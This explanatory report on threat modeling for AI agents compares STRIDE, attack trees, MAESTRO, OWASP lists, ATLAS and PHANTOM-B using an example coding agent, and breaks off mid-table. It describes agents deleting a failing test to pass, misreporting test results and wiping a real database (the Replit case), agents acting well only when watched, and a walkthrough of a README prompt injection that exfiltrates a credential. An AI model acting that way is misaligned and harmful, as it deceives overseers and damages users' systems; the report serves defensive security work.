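# Do written threat models for AI agents anticipate the failures that occur?

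## What is a written threat model, and when has it anticipated a failure?

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what the people responsible plan to do about it. Software engineers have used structured methods to write them for more than 25 years, mainly to find weaknesses in a design while it is still easy to change. They now also write them for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account.

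Written threat models vary a good deal in form. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack accept an analysis paper, an operations guide or the rules of a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. They don't require the document to use the words "threat model", but they want readers to be able to learn from it which threats the designers expected, how the design deals with them, and where its protection stops.

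Suppose a software company gives a coding agent a shell on a developer's laptop, a credential for changing the company's code repository, and access to a package server, from which programs download ready-made components. The developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on securing coding agents, describes the loop that follows. The model reads its context, which is the transcript of the session so far, and proposes a tool call, such as a shell command with its arguments. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, executes the call and adds the output to the context. The model then reads the longer transcript and proposes the next call. Within a few minutes, the agent might read the project's README, install a missing package, edit two source files, run the tests and push the result to the repository.

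### The four questions

Most threat modeling today follows four questions. A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that and, at the end, whether it did a good job. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the questions word by word.

For the coding agent, the answer to the first question is a description of the laptop, the credential, the package server and the connections between them. Many things can go wrong. A stranger could plant instructions in the README. The missing package could contain malicious code. The agent could delete a directory it took for temporary files, or the developer could give it a credential that opens every repository in the company when the task needs only one. Shostack's third question can be answered in four ways: mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone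 else. The company could mitigate the README attack by limiting which servers the shell can reach. It could eliminate one way for the agent to do damage by taking the credential away and having a person push the changes. It might accept that the agent will sometimes break a test.

The last question began as a mechanical check on whether the team had drawn a diagram and found some threats. Shostack later expanded it to ask whether they had filed tickets, and then whether they had fixed the problems. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a statement of principles by 15 practitioners, has a more forgiving version on its page *What is threat modeling?*: "Did we do a good *enough* job?" Shostack also excludes the repair work from threat modeling because counting it makes the practice look slow and expensive. Once a team has found the issues and is tracking them, the threat modeling may be done. That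 is a reasonable way to run a project, but it means a team can complete a threat model without fixing any of the problems it found.

### Diagrams, boundaries and assumptions

Engineers usually answer "What are we working on?" with a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five parts. A process is a task that receives, changes or redirects data, a data store holds data, and an external entity is outside the designers' direct control. Data flows are the movements of data between these parts, and a trust boundary marks where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. In the example, the harness and the shell are processes, the repository is a data store, the developer and the package server are external entities, and a dashed line marks the trust boundary between the laptop and the package server.

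Data flow diagram notation dates from the 1970s. Trust boundaries were added later, and *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls that addition critical. Practitioners still disagree about what "trust boundary" means. Threat Modeling Connect's *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?* cites a 2024–2025 survey in which 72% of organizations used trust boundaries in their models, while 64% of people agreed on the most common definition, a grouping of things that share the same level of trust. *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, explains that Shostack has since shortened the term to "boundary" in the new edition of his textbook because some learners got stuck on the word "trust".

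The most important boundary in an agent's threat model, between trusted instructions and untrusted content, is hard to draw because the model reads both in the same transcript. *Authority Is Not a String* treats the user's request, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer configures) and the user's private settings as trusted. It treats everything from the repository or command output as untrusted, including configuration files that any contributor can edit. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) finds the same problem in an assistant for security analysts, where the central boundary separates trusted instructions from untrusted content and logged-in users from those who have not logged in. A diagram that shows the model as a single box with incoming arrows omits the boundary between instructions and content.

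A diagram also rests on security assumptions, statements that the analyst takes as given. These determine which threats stay on the list. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one document-processing system. (STRIDE is a widely used checklist of six threat types.) Students wrote 91 of the models and experts wrote the other five. About 58% of the students' assumptions and 74% of the experts' excluded threats from further analysis, though the experts' figure rests on only 38 assumptions. A typical assumption, "Encryption keys are stored safely", removes every threat that starts with a stolen key. Van Landuyt and Joosen point out that successful attacks often work by making an assumption false. If the company in the example writes "the package server is internal and therefore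 safe", it will no longer consider malicious packages.

A threat model can at least state its assumptions. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) treats the coding agent as untrusted, but treats the host computer and the software container around the agent as trusted. It excludes escape from the container, a compromised host, and the trustworthiness of the vendor's model from its scope. If an agent did escape, a critic could fairly call that a gap in the protection, but could hardly say the risk had been overlooked.

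### Some terms for what goes wrong

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but obeys as an instruction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives an example in which an attacker adds a line to a project's README telling the AI to download and run a program, and a coding assistant with a shell does so. An agent that is acting for an attacker in this way is an injected agent.

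A misaligned agent knowingly acts against what its developer or user intends, with no attacker involved. A careless user means no harm but gives an agent too much access, poor instructions or too little supervision. The developer with the credential for every repository would be a careless user.

Reward hacking is earning a high score on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, an agent told to make a failing test pass might delete the test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that an imperfect measure of success becomes unreliable under strong pressure to maximize it. An agent can reward hack without knowing that anyone would object, so reward hacking alone does not show misalignment in the sense above.

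A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. *SideKernel* (2026) presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. It aims to keep the agent away from the rest of the machine and to stop it from sending data out or attacking others over the internet. *SideKernel* treats the agent as the adversary, whatever the reason it turned hostile. This makes sense for a sandbox, which has to contain both misaligned agents and agents hijacked by injected instructions. The cause matters more for defenses that act earlier. For example, screening a README for hidden instructions does nothing about a careless user.

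### Named, described, acted on

The word "anticipated" is ambiguous because a team can anticipate a failure to different degrees. At the lowest level, analysts have *named* a threat if its type is on their list. They have *described* it if they have written out how it would unfold in this particular system. Somebody has *acted on* it once a control against it exists.

Suppose an outsider gets a small change accepted into the README of the company's project. The change is an instruction for AI assistants to run a setup command before analyzing the code. The agent runs the command, which reads the repository credential from the shell's environment and sends it to a server the outsider controls. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) works through nearly the same case and observes that the attacker exploits no vulnerability. The shell runs commands and the commands inherit credentials,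 as they normally do.

Now suppose the company's threat model lists "indirect prompt injection", meaning injection through content the agent retrieves. Its engineers could have copied the entry from a threat catalogue, a published list of general threats that analysts apply to their own systems. The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, has such an entry. The company named the threat, but nobody traced or described the path from README to shell to credential to outside server. Nobody limited the shell's outbound connections or moved the credential out of its reach either. The incident passes the first level and fails the third. A spokesperson could truthfully say that the company had foreseen prompt injection, even though the credential was stolen.

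Suppose instead the engineers had written out the whole path and filed a ticket, but the ticket was still in the backlog on the day of the theft. Then the analysis was good but the follow-up was missing. Missing follow-up seems to be common. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organizations and heard that follow-up was mostly ad hoc and usually up to the development team. One interviewee's product owner did not find the results "exciting enough right now". The sample is small, and a government agency supplied the contacts, so the study cannot show how often this happens.

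If a team writes down a threat and deliberately accepts it, the threat counts as described but not acted on. If the threat then occurs, the team misjudged a risk it had identified. If the team builds a control and the control fails, the threat still counts as acted on. The fault then lies in the control or in how the team tested it, and a longer list of threats would probably not have helped.

### Counting hits and misses

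Researchers who test threat modeling in controlled conditions use two measures from information retrieval. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, define them as follows:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

True positives (TP) are real threats that an analysis includes, false negatives (FN) are real threats that it omits, and false positives (FP) are reported threats that are not real. Recall is the share of real threats that the analysis includes, and precision is the share of reported threats that are real. If the coding agent faces 20 real threats and an engineer reports 15 threats, of which 12 are real, recall is 12/20, or 60%, and precision is 12/15, or 80%.

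It is hard to know what the 20 threats are. Scandariato and colleagues had two experts decide in advance which threats from a published catalogue applied to the system under study. A reported threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in that catalogue, applied under the stated assumptions, and came with a realistic description. This makes scoring consistent, but the result depends on how complete the catalogue is. A threat missing from the catalogue could not count as overlooked, and the rule, read literally, would lower the precision of a participant who reported it.

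No complete list of real threats exists for a deployed agent. Incidents reveal some of the threats that a threat model missed, probably skewed toward those that are easy for attackers to exploit or easy for users to get wrong. They reveal almost nothing about precision, the share of listed threats that are real, because a threat that has not materialized in three years may still be real. At most, we can compute the share of incidents that an earlier document anticipated, which is a rough stand-in for recall, the share of real threats that were listed.

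### Three traps in scoring

Some threat model entries are broad enough to fit almost any failure. "Agent takes an unintended action", for example, would cover both the stolen credential and the deleted test. Kohnfelder and Shostack imagine an extreme case, a published threat model whose only sentence declares that all the threats found have been fully mitigated. A useful entry is specific enough that an engineer could read it and know what to build. A summary on the Shostack + Friends Blog of Shostack's 2026 conference talk, *Threat Modeling LLMs*, lists findings that nobody can act on among the faults of existing catalogues for AI. An entry too vague to act on should earn "named" at most.

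Revisions made after an incident are harder to spot. Kohnfelder and Shostack advise teams to update a threat model after an incident, after a prominent attack on another product, and when users turn out to lack the skill that the design relied on. This is good practice, but it can erase the evidence of what a team had anticipated. Someone who read the company's threat model a month after the theft might find the README attack described in full and conclude that the engineers had expected it. Only a version from before the incident can show that they did. Teams that keep their threat models on GitHub, as the Kata Containers project does, leave a history of changes that outsiders can check, while a replaced PDF may leave none. Even the last version before an incident may describe an agent that did not yet have a shell, because Verreydt and colleagues found that threat modeling remains mostly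 a one-time activity.

Incident records also omit threats that someone prevented. If the company had blocked outbound connections, the setup command would have failed, the credential would not have leaked, and no incident database would contain the case. Interviewees told Verreydt and colleagues that threat modeling during a procurement had later prevented a specific ransomware attack, a kind of success that outsiders rarely hear about. A score based on incidents leaves out such successes and so makes threat models look worse than they are, though it is hard to say by how much. An absence of incidents may mean that the controls work, but Kohnfelder and Shostack note that even severe flaws can go undetected for years because no attacker has looked for them. They regard a history of zero incidents as hardly any evidence of security.

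### Unpublished documents

Many threat models are not public. Kohnfelder and Shostack say that countless examples are covered by non-disclosure agreements. Their informally compiled list of published threat models has a dozen entries and a pointer to a longer collection. It includes SecureDrop, a system that whistleblowers use to send documents to journalists, the cloud software Kubernetes, and Meta's Private Processing service for AI. From late 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require the technical documentation for many products to include a cybersecurity risk assessment. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider this tantamount to requiring publication, which may be optimistic, since a company can keep technical documentation without publishing it.

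What companies publish limits every comparison between threat models and incidents. The published threat models are unlikely to be typical, because the companies proudest of their security work have the most reason to show it. They may also be less detailed than the internal versions, since Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest redacting trade secrets and publishing only a summary when the internal version is long. A threat that is only named in public may have a full description inside the company, and one that is missing in public may be on an internal list. An outsider can use a dated document to show that a company wrote a threat down before it materialized. Showing that nobody at the company did so is much harder, and usually takes an investigation or an unusually frank account from the company.

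## How do threat-modeling methods work when the system is an AI agent?

The threats a team writes down depend partly on the method it uses to find them. STRIDE, the checklist of six threat types, dates from 1 April 1999, when Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) recommended it to all of Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Since early 2025, several groups have published threat-modeling tools for AI agents, usually arguing that STRIDE is not enough. The coding agent from the previous section is a convenient test of that argument.

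### Applying STRIDE to the coding agent

Hernan, Lambert and colleagues set out the procedure for Microsoft in *Threat Modeling* (2006). The analyst draws the system, considers which of six threats could affect each element, and plans a response. Each threat defeats a property that designers want: spoofing defeats authentication, tampering defeats integrity, repudiation defeats non-repudiation, information disclosure defeats confidentiality, denial of service defeats availability, and elevation of privilege defeats authorization.

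The diagram so far has a harness, a shell, a repository, a developer and a package server. It also needs the model as a separate process, because an analyst who draws the model as part of the harness cannot show the text that flows into it. The transcript and the shell's environment, which holds the repository credential, should appear as data stores. Hernan and colleagues also want every data store to have a visible reader or writer. Outside contributors, who include the eventual attacker, write to the repository, so the diagram needs them as a third external entity.

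The next step is to match elements with threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* explains that only some of the six threat categories apply to each type of element. This keeps the work manageable.

| Element type | In the coding agent | Categories that apply | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entities | Developer, package server, outside contributors | Spoofing, repudiation | 6 |
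| Processes | Harness, model, shell | All six | 18 |
| Data stores | Repository, transcript, shell environment | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | 9 |
| Data flows | Eight connections between these parts | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | 24 |

That makes 57 questions. Logs add another, because Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* applies repudiation to data stores as well: an attacker may flood a log in order to deny an action later. The transcript is the main log of what the agent did, so the total is 58. Many of the questions have dull answers. Some of the better ones are:

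- Spoofing: a server with a lookalike name supplies packages in place of the real one.
- Tampering: an attacker replaces a package on the server, or a contributor plants instructions in the README.
- Repudiation: the agent pushes a bad change with the developer's credential, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them did it.
- Information disclosure: a command prints the credential, which enters the transcript and goes to the model's vendor.
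- Denial of service: the agent reruns a slow test suite until the month's budget for the model is gone.
- Elevation of privilege: a contributor who may not push to the repository gets the agent to push for them.

Security engineers call the agent in the last example a confused deputy, a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. So STRIDE can cover prompt injection if the analyst knows that a model may obey text in a README.

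Finally, the analyst records the assumptions. For this system, they might be that the package server's certificate is genuine, that the vendor handles transcripts properly, and that a person reviews outside contributions. Analysts usually also assume, without writing it down, that the agent is trying to do what the developer asked.

### Legitimate permissions, wrong goal

Stolen credentials and tampered packages are easy to identify in this exercise because each belongs to an element on the diagram and a category on the chart. An agent that deletes a failing test so that the test suite passes is harder to classify. Nobody has impersonated anyone, no data has leaked, the transcript shows what happened, and the agent gained no privilege because it already had permission to edit the repository.

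Tampering is the closest category for an agent that deletes a needed test. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as data changing only "in appropriate ways by appropriate people", and the deletion is an inappropriate change by a party authorized to make changes. If the agent deletes a directory that it mistook for temporary files, the analyst could also classify the loss as denial of service. Hernan and colleagues sensibly advise readers not to worry too much about such labels.

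The problem arises before the analyst labels a threat. An analyst thinking about tampering naturally looks for people who could alter the repository but shouldn't, which leaves out the agent because altering the repository is its job. Nothing on the chart leads the analyst to consider a permitted change made for a bad reason. STRIDE's developers were aware of the idea, though. In their worked example of a sales database, Hernan and colleagues warn that attackers may be insiders with legitimate access.

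Microsoft's explanation of STRIDE-per-element also treats the threats to an element as permanent, as long as the diagram is accurate and the design stays the same. That premise is harder to rely on with agents, because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent with a new version that behaves differently, and the diagram will stay the same. *Threat Taxonomy*, part of an online playbook for agent threat modeling, describes a similar problem in which a tool server changes its description of a tool after the user has approved it. Because the model reads the description to decide how to use the tool, its behavior may change even if no one changes the agent.

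### One attack, analyzed twice

In the README attack, a planted instruction leads the agent to send the repository credential to an outsider. A hurried reviewer who assessed the parts one at a time might find nothing broken and approve all five. The contribution went through normal review. The README is a text file with no privileges. The harness executes the calls that the model proposes, as its designers intended. The shell passes its environment to the commands it runs, like any other shell. Outbound connections are open because packages come from the network.

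Schneider's practitioner's guide, *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026), makes the same point about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that attackers could exploit without a click from the user. In the guide's example, reviewers who check each component separately approve the email intake, document retrieval, planner and tool connectors, yet a malicious input can pass through all four and leak private data.

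The illustration is a little unfair to STRIDE. The imaginary reviewer in it passes the retrieval step partly because the system places "no direct trust" in retrieved content, which turned out to be false. A reviewer who recorded that as an assumption could have tested it. Still, the underlying objection is right, and Hernan and colleagues conceded it in 2006. They could not show that components that each resist spoofing still resist it when combined. They added that threats often appear only when systems are combined, because the combination violates assumptions their designers made.

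An attack tree starts from the other end. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it underneath. An OR node succeeds if any of its children does, while an AND node needs all of them. For the stolen credential, a small tree might look like this:

- Goal: get the repository credential to an outsider (OR)
  - A. Trick the developer into revealing it
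  - B. Use a malicious package (AND)
    - The agent installs the package
    - The package's install script can read the credential
    - The script can reach an outside server
  - C. Use the README (AND)
    - A maintainer accepts the change
    - The agent obeys the text
    - The resulting command can read the credential
    - The command can reach an outside server

Schneier then assigns values to the leaves and works upward. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that route A costs an attacker $1,000, B costs $500 and C costs $200. The goal then costs $200. If the company screens READMEs for hidden instructions and so raises the cost of C to $2,000, the cost of the goal rises only to $500, because the attacker switches to the package, route B. If the company instead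 moves the credential out of the shell's reach, a leaf that both B and C require becomes impossible. Both AND nodes fail, and the cheapest remaining attack is A, at $1,000.

The STRIDE list contained the planted README, the tampered package and the exposed credential as separate entries under separate elements, but it didn't show that one change would block two attack routes. That connection is most of what the component-by-component analysis misses.

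It may also omit the destination. The original diagram has an arrow from the shell to the package server but none to the outsider's server, since nobody intended the shell to connect there. A useful diagram has to show every place the shell *can* reach. Schneider recommends a quick check from the developer Simon Willison that catches much of this without a tree. A session is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, all of which the coding agent has.

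Attack trees can also miss failures. Schneier warns that the analyst may always have forgotten an attack. More importantly here, a tree covers only the ways to reach the outcome at its root, so one whose root is "get the credential to an outsider" will never include the deleted test. An analyst could put "a needed test disappears" at the root, much as safety engineers do with unwanted events in fault trees, but would have to think of that outcome first.

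Teams can use the two methods together. Hernan and colleagues recommend using STRIDE to find general threats and then prebuilt threat trees to find specific attacks. In their example, they found a replay attack, in which a salesperson submits the same sales twice, by working through the tree's questions. They admit that their discussion had overlooked this attack until then.

### MAESTRO: seven layers

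In MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), the analyst assigns each part of the system to one of seven architectural layers and works through a list of threats for each layer. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced the method on 6 February 2025 on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

| Layer | In the coding agent | A threat from Huang's list |
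|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The vendor's model | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior |
| 2. Data operations | Repository contents, transcript | Altered data that leads to wrong actions |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Harness | Malicious code in a library the harness uses |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Laptop, shell, network | An attacker moving from one machine to others |
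| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, test results | Secrets leaking through logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Credential, access rules | A compromised security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Developer, package server | Manipulation of the agent's goals or tools |

The analyst then looks for threats that cross layers, rates likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, and monitors the result. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a container in layer 4 and plants false data in layer 2, which poisons the next update of the model in layer 1. The README attack would run from the repository (layer 2) through the model (layer 1) and the harness (layer 3) to the shell (layer 4).

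This explicit step for crossing layers is MAESTRO's clearest improvement on a bare STRIDE chart. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, from the same playbook as the threat taxonomy above, expands the method to ten phases and provides seven ready-made cross-layer patterns, including the confused deputy. An analyst using that pattern would probably find the README attack. However, the patterns only help with paths that somebody has already noticed, and the analyst still has to trace them through the actual system.

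MAESTRO also draws attention to parts of the system that a developer's diagram tends to omit, such as the model's training data and the logs that people use to judge the agent. But every threat that Huang lists in layer 6 concerns AI agents that do security work, such as attackers evading them or stealing their models. The company in the example has no such agents, and the list doesn't include its overly broad credential. The playbook fills this gap by adding secrets management and access control to layer 6 and excessive permissions to layer 4. Two teams that report using MAESTRO may therefore have used rather different checklists.

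### OWASP's two lists

OWASP is a nonprofit foundation known for its rankings of weaknesses in web applications. Its *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) first appeared on 17 February with threats numbered T1 to T15, and a December revision added T16 and T17. OWASP chose not to follow a single methodology because it thought methodologies can deter newcomers. It provides a reference architecture and six yes-or-no questions for identifying the relevant threats.

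| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the agent decide its own steps? | T6 goal manipulation, T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviors, T8 untraceability |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning, T5 cascading hallucinations |
| Does it act through tools? | T2 tool misuse, T3 privilege compromise, T4 resource overload, T11 unexpected code execution, T16 abuse of agent protocols, T17 supply chain compromise |
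| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing |
| Does it need people to take part? | T10 overwhelming human reviewers, T15 human manipulation |
| Do several agents interact? | T12 communication poisoning, T13 rogue agents, T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |

For the coding agent, the first five answers are yes, since OWASP counts short-term context as memory. That leaves 14 of the 17 threats, so the questions do little to narrow the list. The threat descriptions are more useful. T2, tool misuse, covers one of the cases that had no obvious place in STRIDE. OWASP defines it as attackers getting an agent to abuse its tools while "operating within authorized permissions".

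The deleted test would have to come under T7. In OWASP's main table, T7 covers agents that develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". The longer description, a few pages later, begins with attackers exploiting prompt injection. An analyst who read only that description could easily conclude that the deleted test was out of scope.

On 23 April 2025, OWASP published its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0*, which applies the threat list to systems of several cooperating agents. The MAESTRO playbook draws on that guide and numbers its own additional threats T16 to T47, with a warning that these are not official. OWASP later reused T16 and T17, so anyone checking whether a team had listed "T16" before an incident needs to know which document the team was using.

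OWASP (2025) released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025. Its entries, ASI01 to ASI10, are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) explains that its contributors designed the entries to address risks that had already appeared in incidents, such as EchoLeak for ASI01. That makes the list more practical, but only later incidents can show whether it anticipates failures.

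Even OWASP has trouble sorting incidents into these categories. In one of its examples, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the case under rogue agents. The December revision of the threat list, from the same project in the same month, lists it under supply chain attacks and cites poor separation between test and production systems as one cause. Both classifications are plausible, but a team that had prepared for "supply chain" threats by checking its packages would have done nothing to address a failure like Replit's.

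Finding the right entry also doesn't ensure that a team builds the right control. In May 2026 OWASP published a table that links each of the ten risks to requirements in AIUC-1, an audited security standard for agents. Schneider points out the table's own caveat that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". A company could satisfy every requirement linked to goal hijack and still leave open the path from README to credential.

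### ATLAS and PHANTOM-B

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. It is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as initial access or exfiltration, and a technique is a way to achieve it. The README attack would be listed as prompt injection, then credential theft, then exfiltration. This gives defenders a common vocabulary for attacks in progress, and the order of the stages shows some of the connections between steps that a component-by-component review loses.

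A catalogue of attacker techniques, such as ATLAS, is of little use when there is no attacker. *Rogue AI Part 4*, by the security vendor Trend Micro, notes that accidental risk often stems from a weakness rather than from an ATLAS technique. In the case of the deleted test, the weakness was that the company let the agent edit the tests that measured its work.

Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, takes a lighter approach. Shostack, who also co-wrote the 2006 article on STRIDE, published this mnemonic in July 2026 for teams that call a large language model from their own software. It has eight prompts, which for the coding agent might lead to questions like these:

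- Prompt injection: can text in the README act as an instruction?
- Hallucination: what happens if the agent invents a package name and a criminal has registered it?
- Anthropomorphization: does the design depend on the agent respecting "never delete tests" as a conscientious employee would?
- Non-explainability: could the company reconstruct why the agent pushed a change?
- Training issues: could planted or poor training data affect the code it writes?
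- Over-reliance: does the agent's code reach production without review?
- Missing security engineering: has anyone limited the credential to one repository?
- Biases: does the agent favor familiar packages over better-maintained ones?

Shostack says these are prompts for finding threats, not categories for sorting them. A team that finds a problem doesn't have to classify it, which avoids the difficulty OWASP had with Replit.

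Shostack also says that PHANTOM-B does not cover threats to those who train models. It includes no defenses, because these are available elsewhere and change faster than the threats do. It puts practical use ahead of covering the academic literature, and it is not meant to be the authoritative source on any threat. It applies only to the language-model parts of a system, while STRIDE still applies to the whole system, so an analyst who used PHANTOM-B alone could miss the lookalike package server.

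Two of the prompts lead a reviewer fairly directly to the deleted test, and neither requires an attacker. A reviewer thinking about over-reliance would ask who checks the agent's changes, and one thinking about anthropomorphization would stop treating a written instruction as a reliable control. None of the prompts covers an agent that knowingly works against its user, and Shostack regards attributing intent to a language model as itself a mistake.

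Shostack's paper compares the tools on effort and detail. It rates PHANTOM-B low on effort to learn and effort to use, and ATLAS high on both. It rates MAESTRO "very high" on effort to learn, but does not evaluate the detail or distinctiveness of its threats. These are one expert's judgments about his own tool and its competitors. The effort ratings are plausible, since PHANTOM-B is eight words long and ATLAS is a large catalogue, but they don't show which tool finds more threats.

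### Does STRIDE fail for agents?

Huang calls STRIDE a good starting point but argues that it lacks the scope to cover data poisoning, unpredictable autonomous behavior and interactions between agents. Schneider objects that an analyst using STRIDE treats the steps of an attack as separate events. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, finds the problem in the diagram, where an agent has no fixed role because it can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once.

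All three argue from examples, and some of those examples support the opposing view. In Bishop Fox's simplest case, an agent only looks up travel data inside a company. Bishop Fox finds that replacing the agent with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats, and that STRIDE handles the case well. In its most complicated case, the agent has permission to alter a database of travel approvals. Bishop Fox assigns this threat to MAESTRO's layer 4 but notes that it is also tampering under STRIDE.

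Defenders of STRIDE reply that the agent can be drawn as an actor. Bishop Fox reports that some organizations already begin their threat models by assuming their own agents are insider threats. For the coding agent, this means moving the model out of the trusted part of the diagram and making it an external entity.

Treating the model as an external entity improves the analysis because the boundary now runs between the model and the harness, and every tool call crosses it. The method prompts only two questions about the model itself, on spoofing and repudiation, instead of six. But the analyst now has to consider what the harness, the shell and the repository would do if the model sent them anything at all. The agent has permission to edit the repository, so it is now listed among those who could tamper with it, and the analysis now catches the deleted test. It also catches the README attack,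 because it no longer matters why the model sent the command.

STRIDE can represent an agent misusing legitimate permissions if the agent is drawn as an external entity. Hernan and colleagues redrew salespeople's computers this way in 2006, and called the change powerful because an attacker is free to do whatever he or she chooses. But the standard STRIDE chart won't prompt anyone to redraw the diagram, so whoever does it must already suspect the agent.

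Redrawing also produces a very long list of threats. If the model might send any command, it might delete tests, insert a backdoor, or read every file on the laptop. The company cannot forbid all edits to the repository without making the agent useless, so it has to decide which edits to allow for which tasks. To decide that, the team needs to know how agents tend to go wrong in practice. STRIDE doesn't include this information, though T7 and PHANTOM-B's prompts include some of it in general terms.

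The reply doesn't cover the careless user either. A developer who gives the agent a credential for every repository is an external entity, for which the chart lists only spoofing and repudiation, and neither describes the mistake. A good analyst may well catch it without help from the chart, because Hernan and colleagues include least privilege (giving each part only the access it needs) among their design principles.

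## Whom do published threat models for agents treat as the source of harm?

Suppose the company's coding agent deletes a branch that other developers were using. An outsider may have stolen the agent's credentials or planted an instruction in the README. The developer may have asked for a cleanup without saying which branches to keep. The agent may have mistaken the branch for its own or pursued a goal that nobody gave it. The damage is the same in each case, but an analyst would have to make different assumptions about goals, access and skill to foresee it, and different controls would have prevented it.

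### Five sources, and groups of agents

Outside attackers want something specific, such as data, money or disruption. They start with no access, or only the access that any contributor or customer has, but may be highly skilled and willing to try many times. The usual controls for keeping them out are authentication, signed packages, review of contributions and rate limits. Someone who opens an account to misuse the agent also counts as an outside attacker, because the company has no more reason to trust them than any other stranger.

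An agent hijacked by prompt injection pursues the attacker's goal with its own access and skill. An attacker who couldn't write a working shell script can plant one sentence in text the agent reads and have the agent write the script. Authentication doesn't prevent this because the agent is already logged in. The company can screen what the agent reads, keep secrets out of sessions that handle untrusted text, restrict outbound connections, and require approval for consequential actions.

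A careless user has no harmful goal but has legitimate access, often including permission to turn off safeguards. The analyst should assume that this user has ordinary skill and only a vague idea of what the agent can do. Safe defaults, narrow credentials and settings that only an administrator can change help limit the harm.

An agent that errs in good faith appears to be trying to do the task but is wrong about a fact, such as who owns a branch or whether a database is a test copy. It may carry out the wrong action very competently. Backups, reversible operations, separate test systems and having the agent ask before any irreversible step limit the damage.

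An analyst modeling a misaligned agent assumes that its goal conflicts with what the developer or user wants, that it makes full use of its permissions, and that it is skilled enough to notice and avoid safeguards. Such an agent might behave well whenever someone is likely to be watching. The analyst therefore can't rely on controls that need the agent's cooperation, including instructions in its prompt and its own account of what it did. The remaining options are containment, monitors that the agent can't influence, and tests that it can't distinguish from real work.

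Groups of agents can involve any of these sources of harm. They also pool their access and can pass bad instructions to each other. In an April 2025 example from the software company SAS, a coding agent's goals drift toward writing only video games, and it persuades a second agent, which manages the user's calendar, to schedule gaming sessions. Neither agent is malicious or exceeds its permissions. SAS proposes marking where agents exchange goals on the threat model diagram, much as analysts mark trust boundaries. Developers can then check those messages or stop the agents from communicating.

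Real cases do not always have a single source of harm. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user who tells an assistant to plan the day efficiently. The assistant cancels a doctor's appointment to make room for work. The user gave a vague instruction, and the agent interpreted it badly. An analyst could find this scenario by considering either the user or the agent as a source of harm, but probably not by considering only attackers.

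### Five documents for actual agents

Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera applied their framework to AI-Q, a research assistant that searches documents and the web and writes reports. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the defenses around Google's browser agent. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026) covers an open-source personal agent that people message through apps such as WhatsApp and that can run commands on their computers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a short threat model for a coding agent. Apache Magpie (2026) is the threat model for an open-source framework that software maintainers use to handle security reports, code review and releases.

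In the table, a source is "acted on" if the document presents a control that covers it, and "named" if the document only mentions it.

| Agent | Date | Outside attacker | Injected agent | Careless user | Good-faith error | Misaligned agent | Groups of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Ghosh and colleagues) | November 2025 | Acted on | Acted on | Named | Named | Named | Named |
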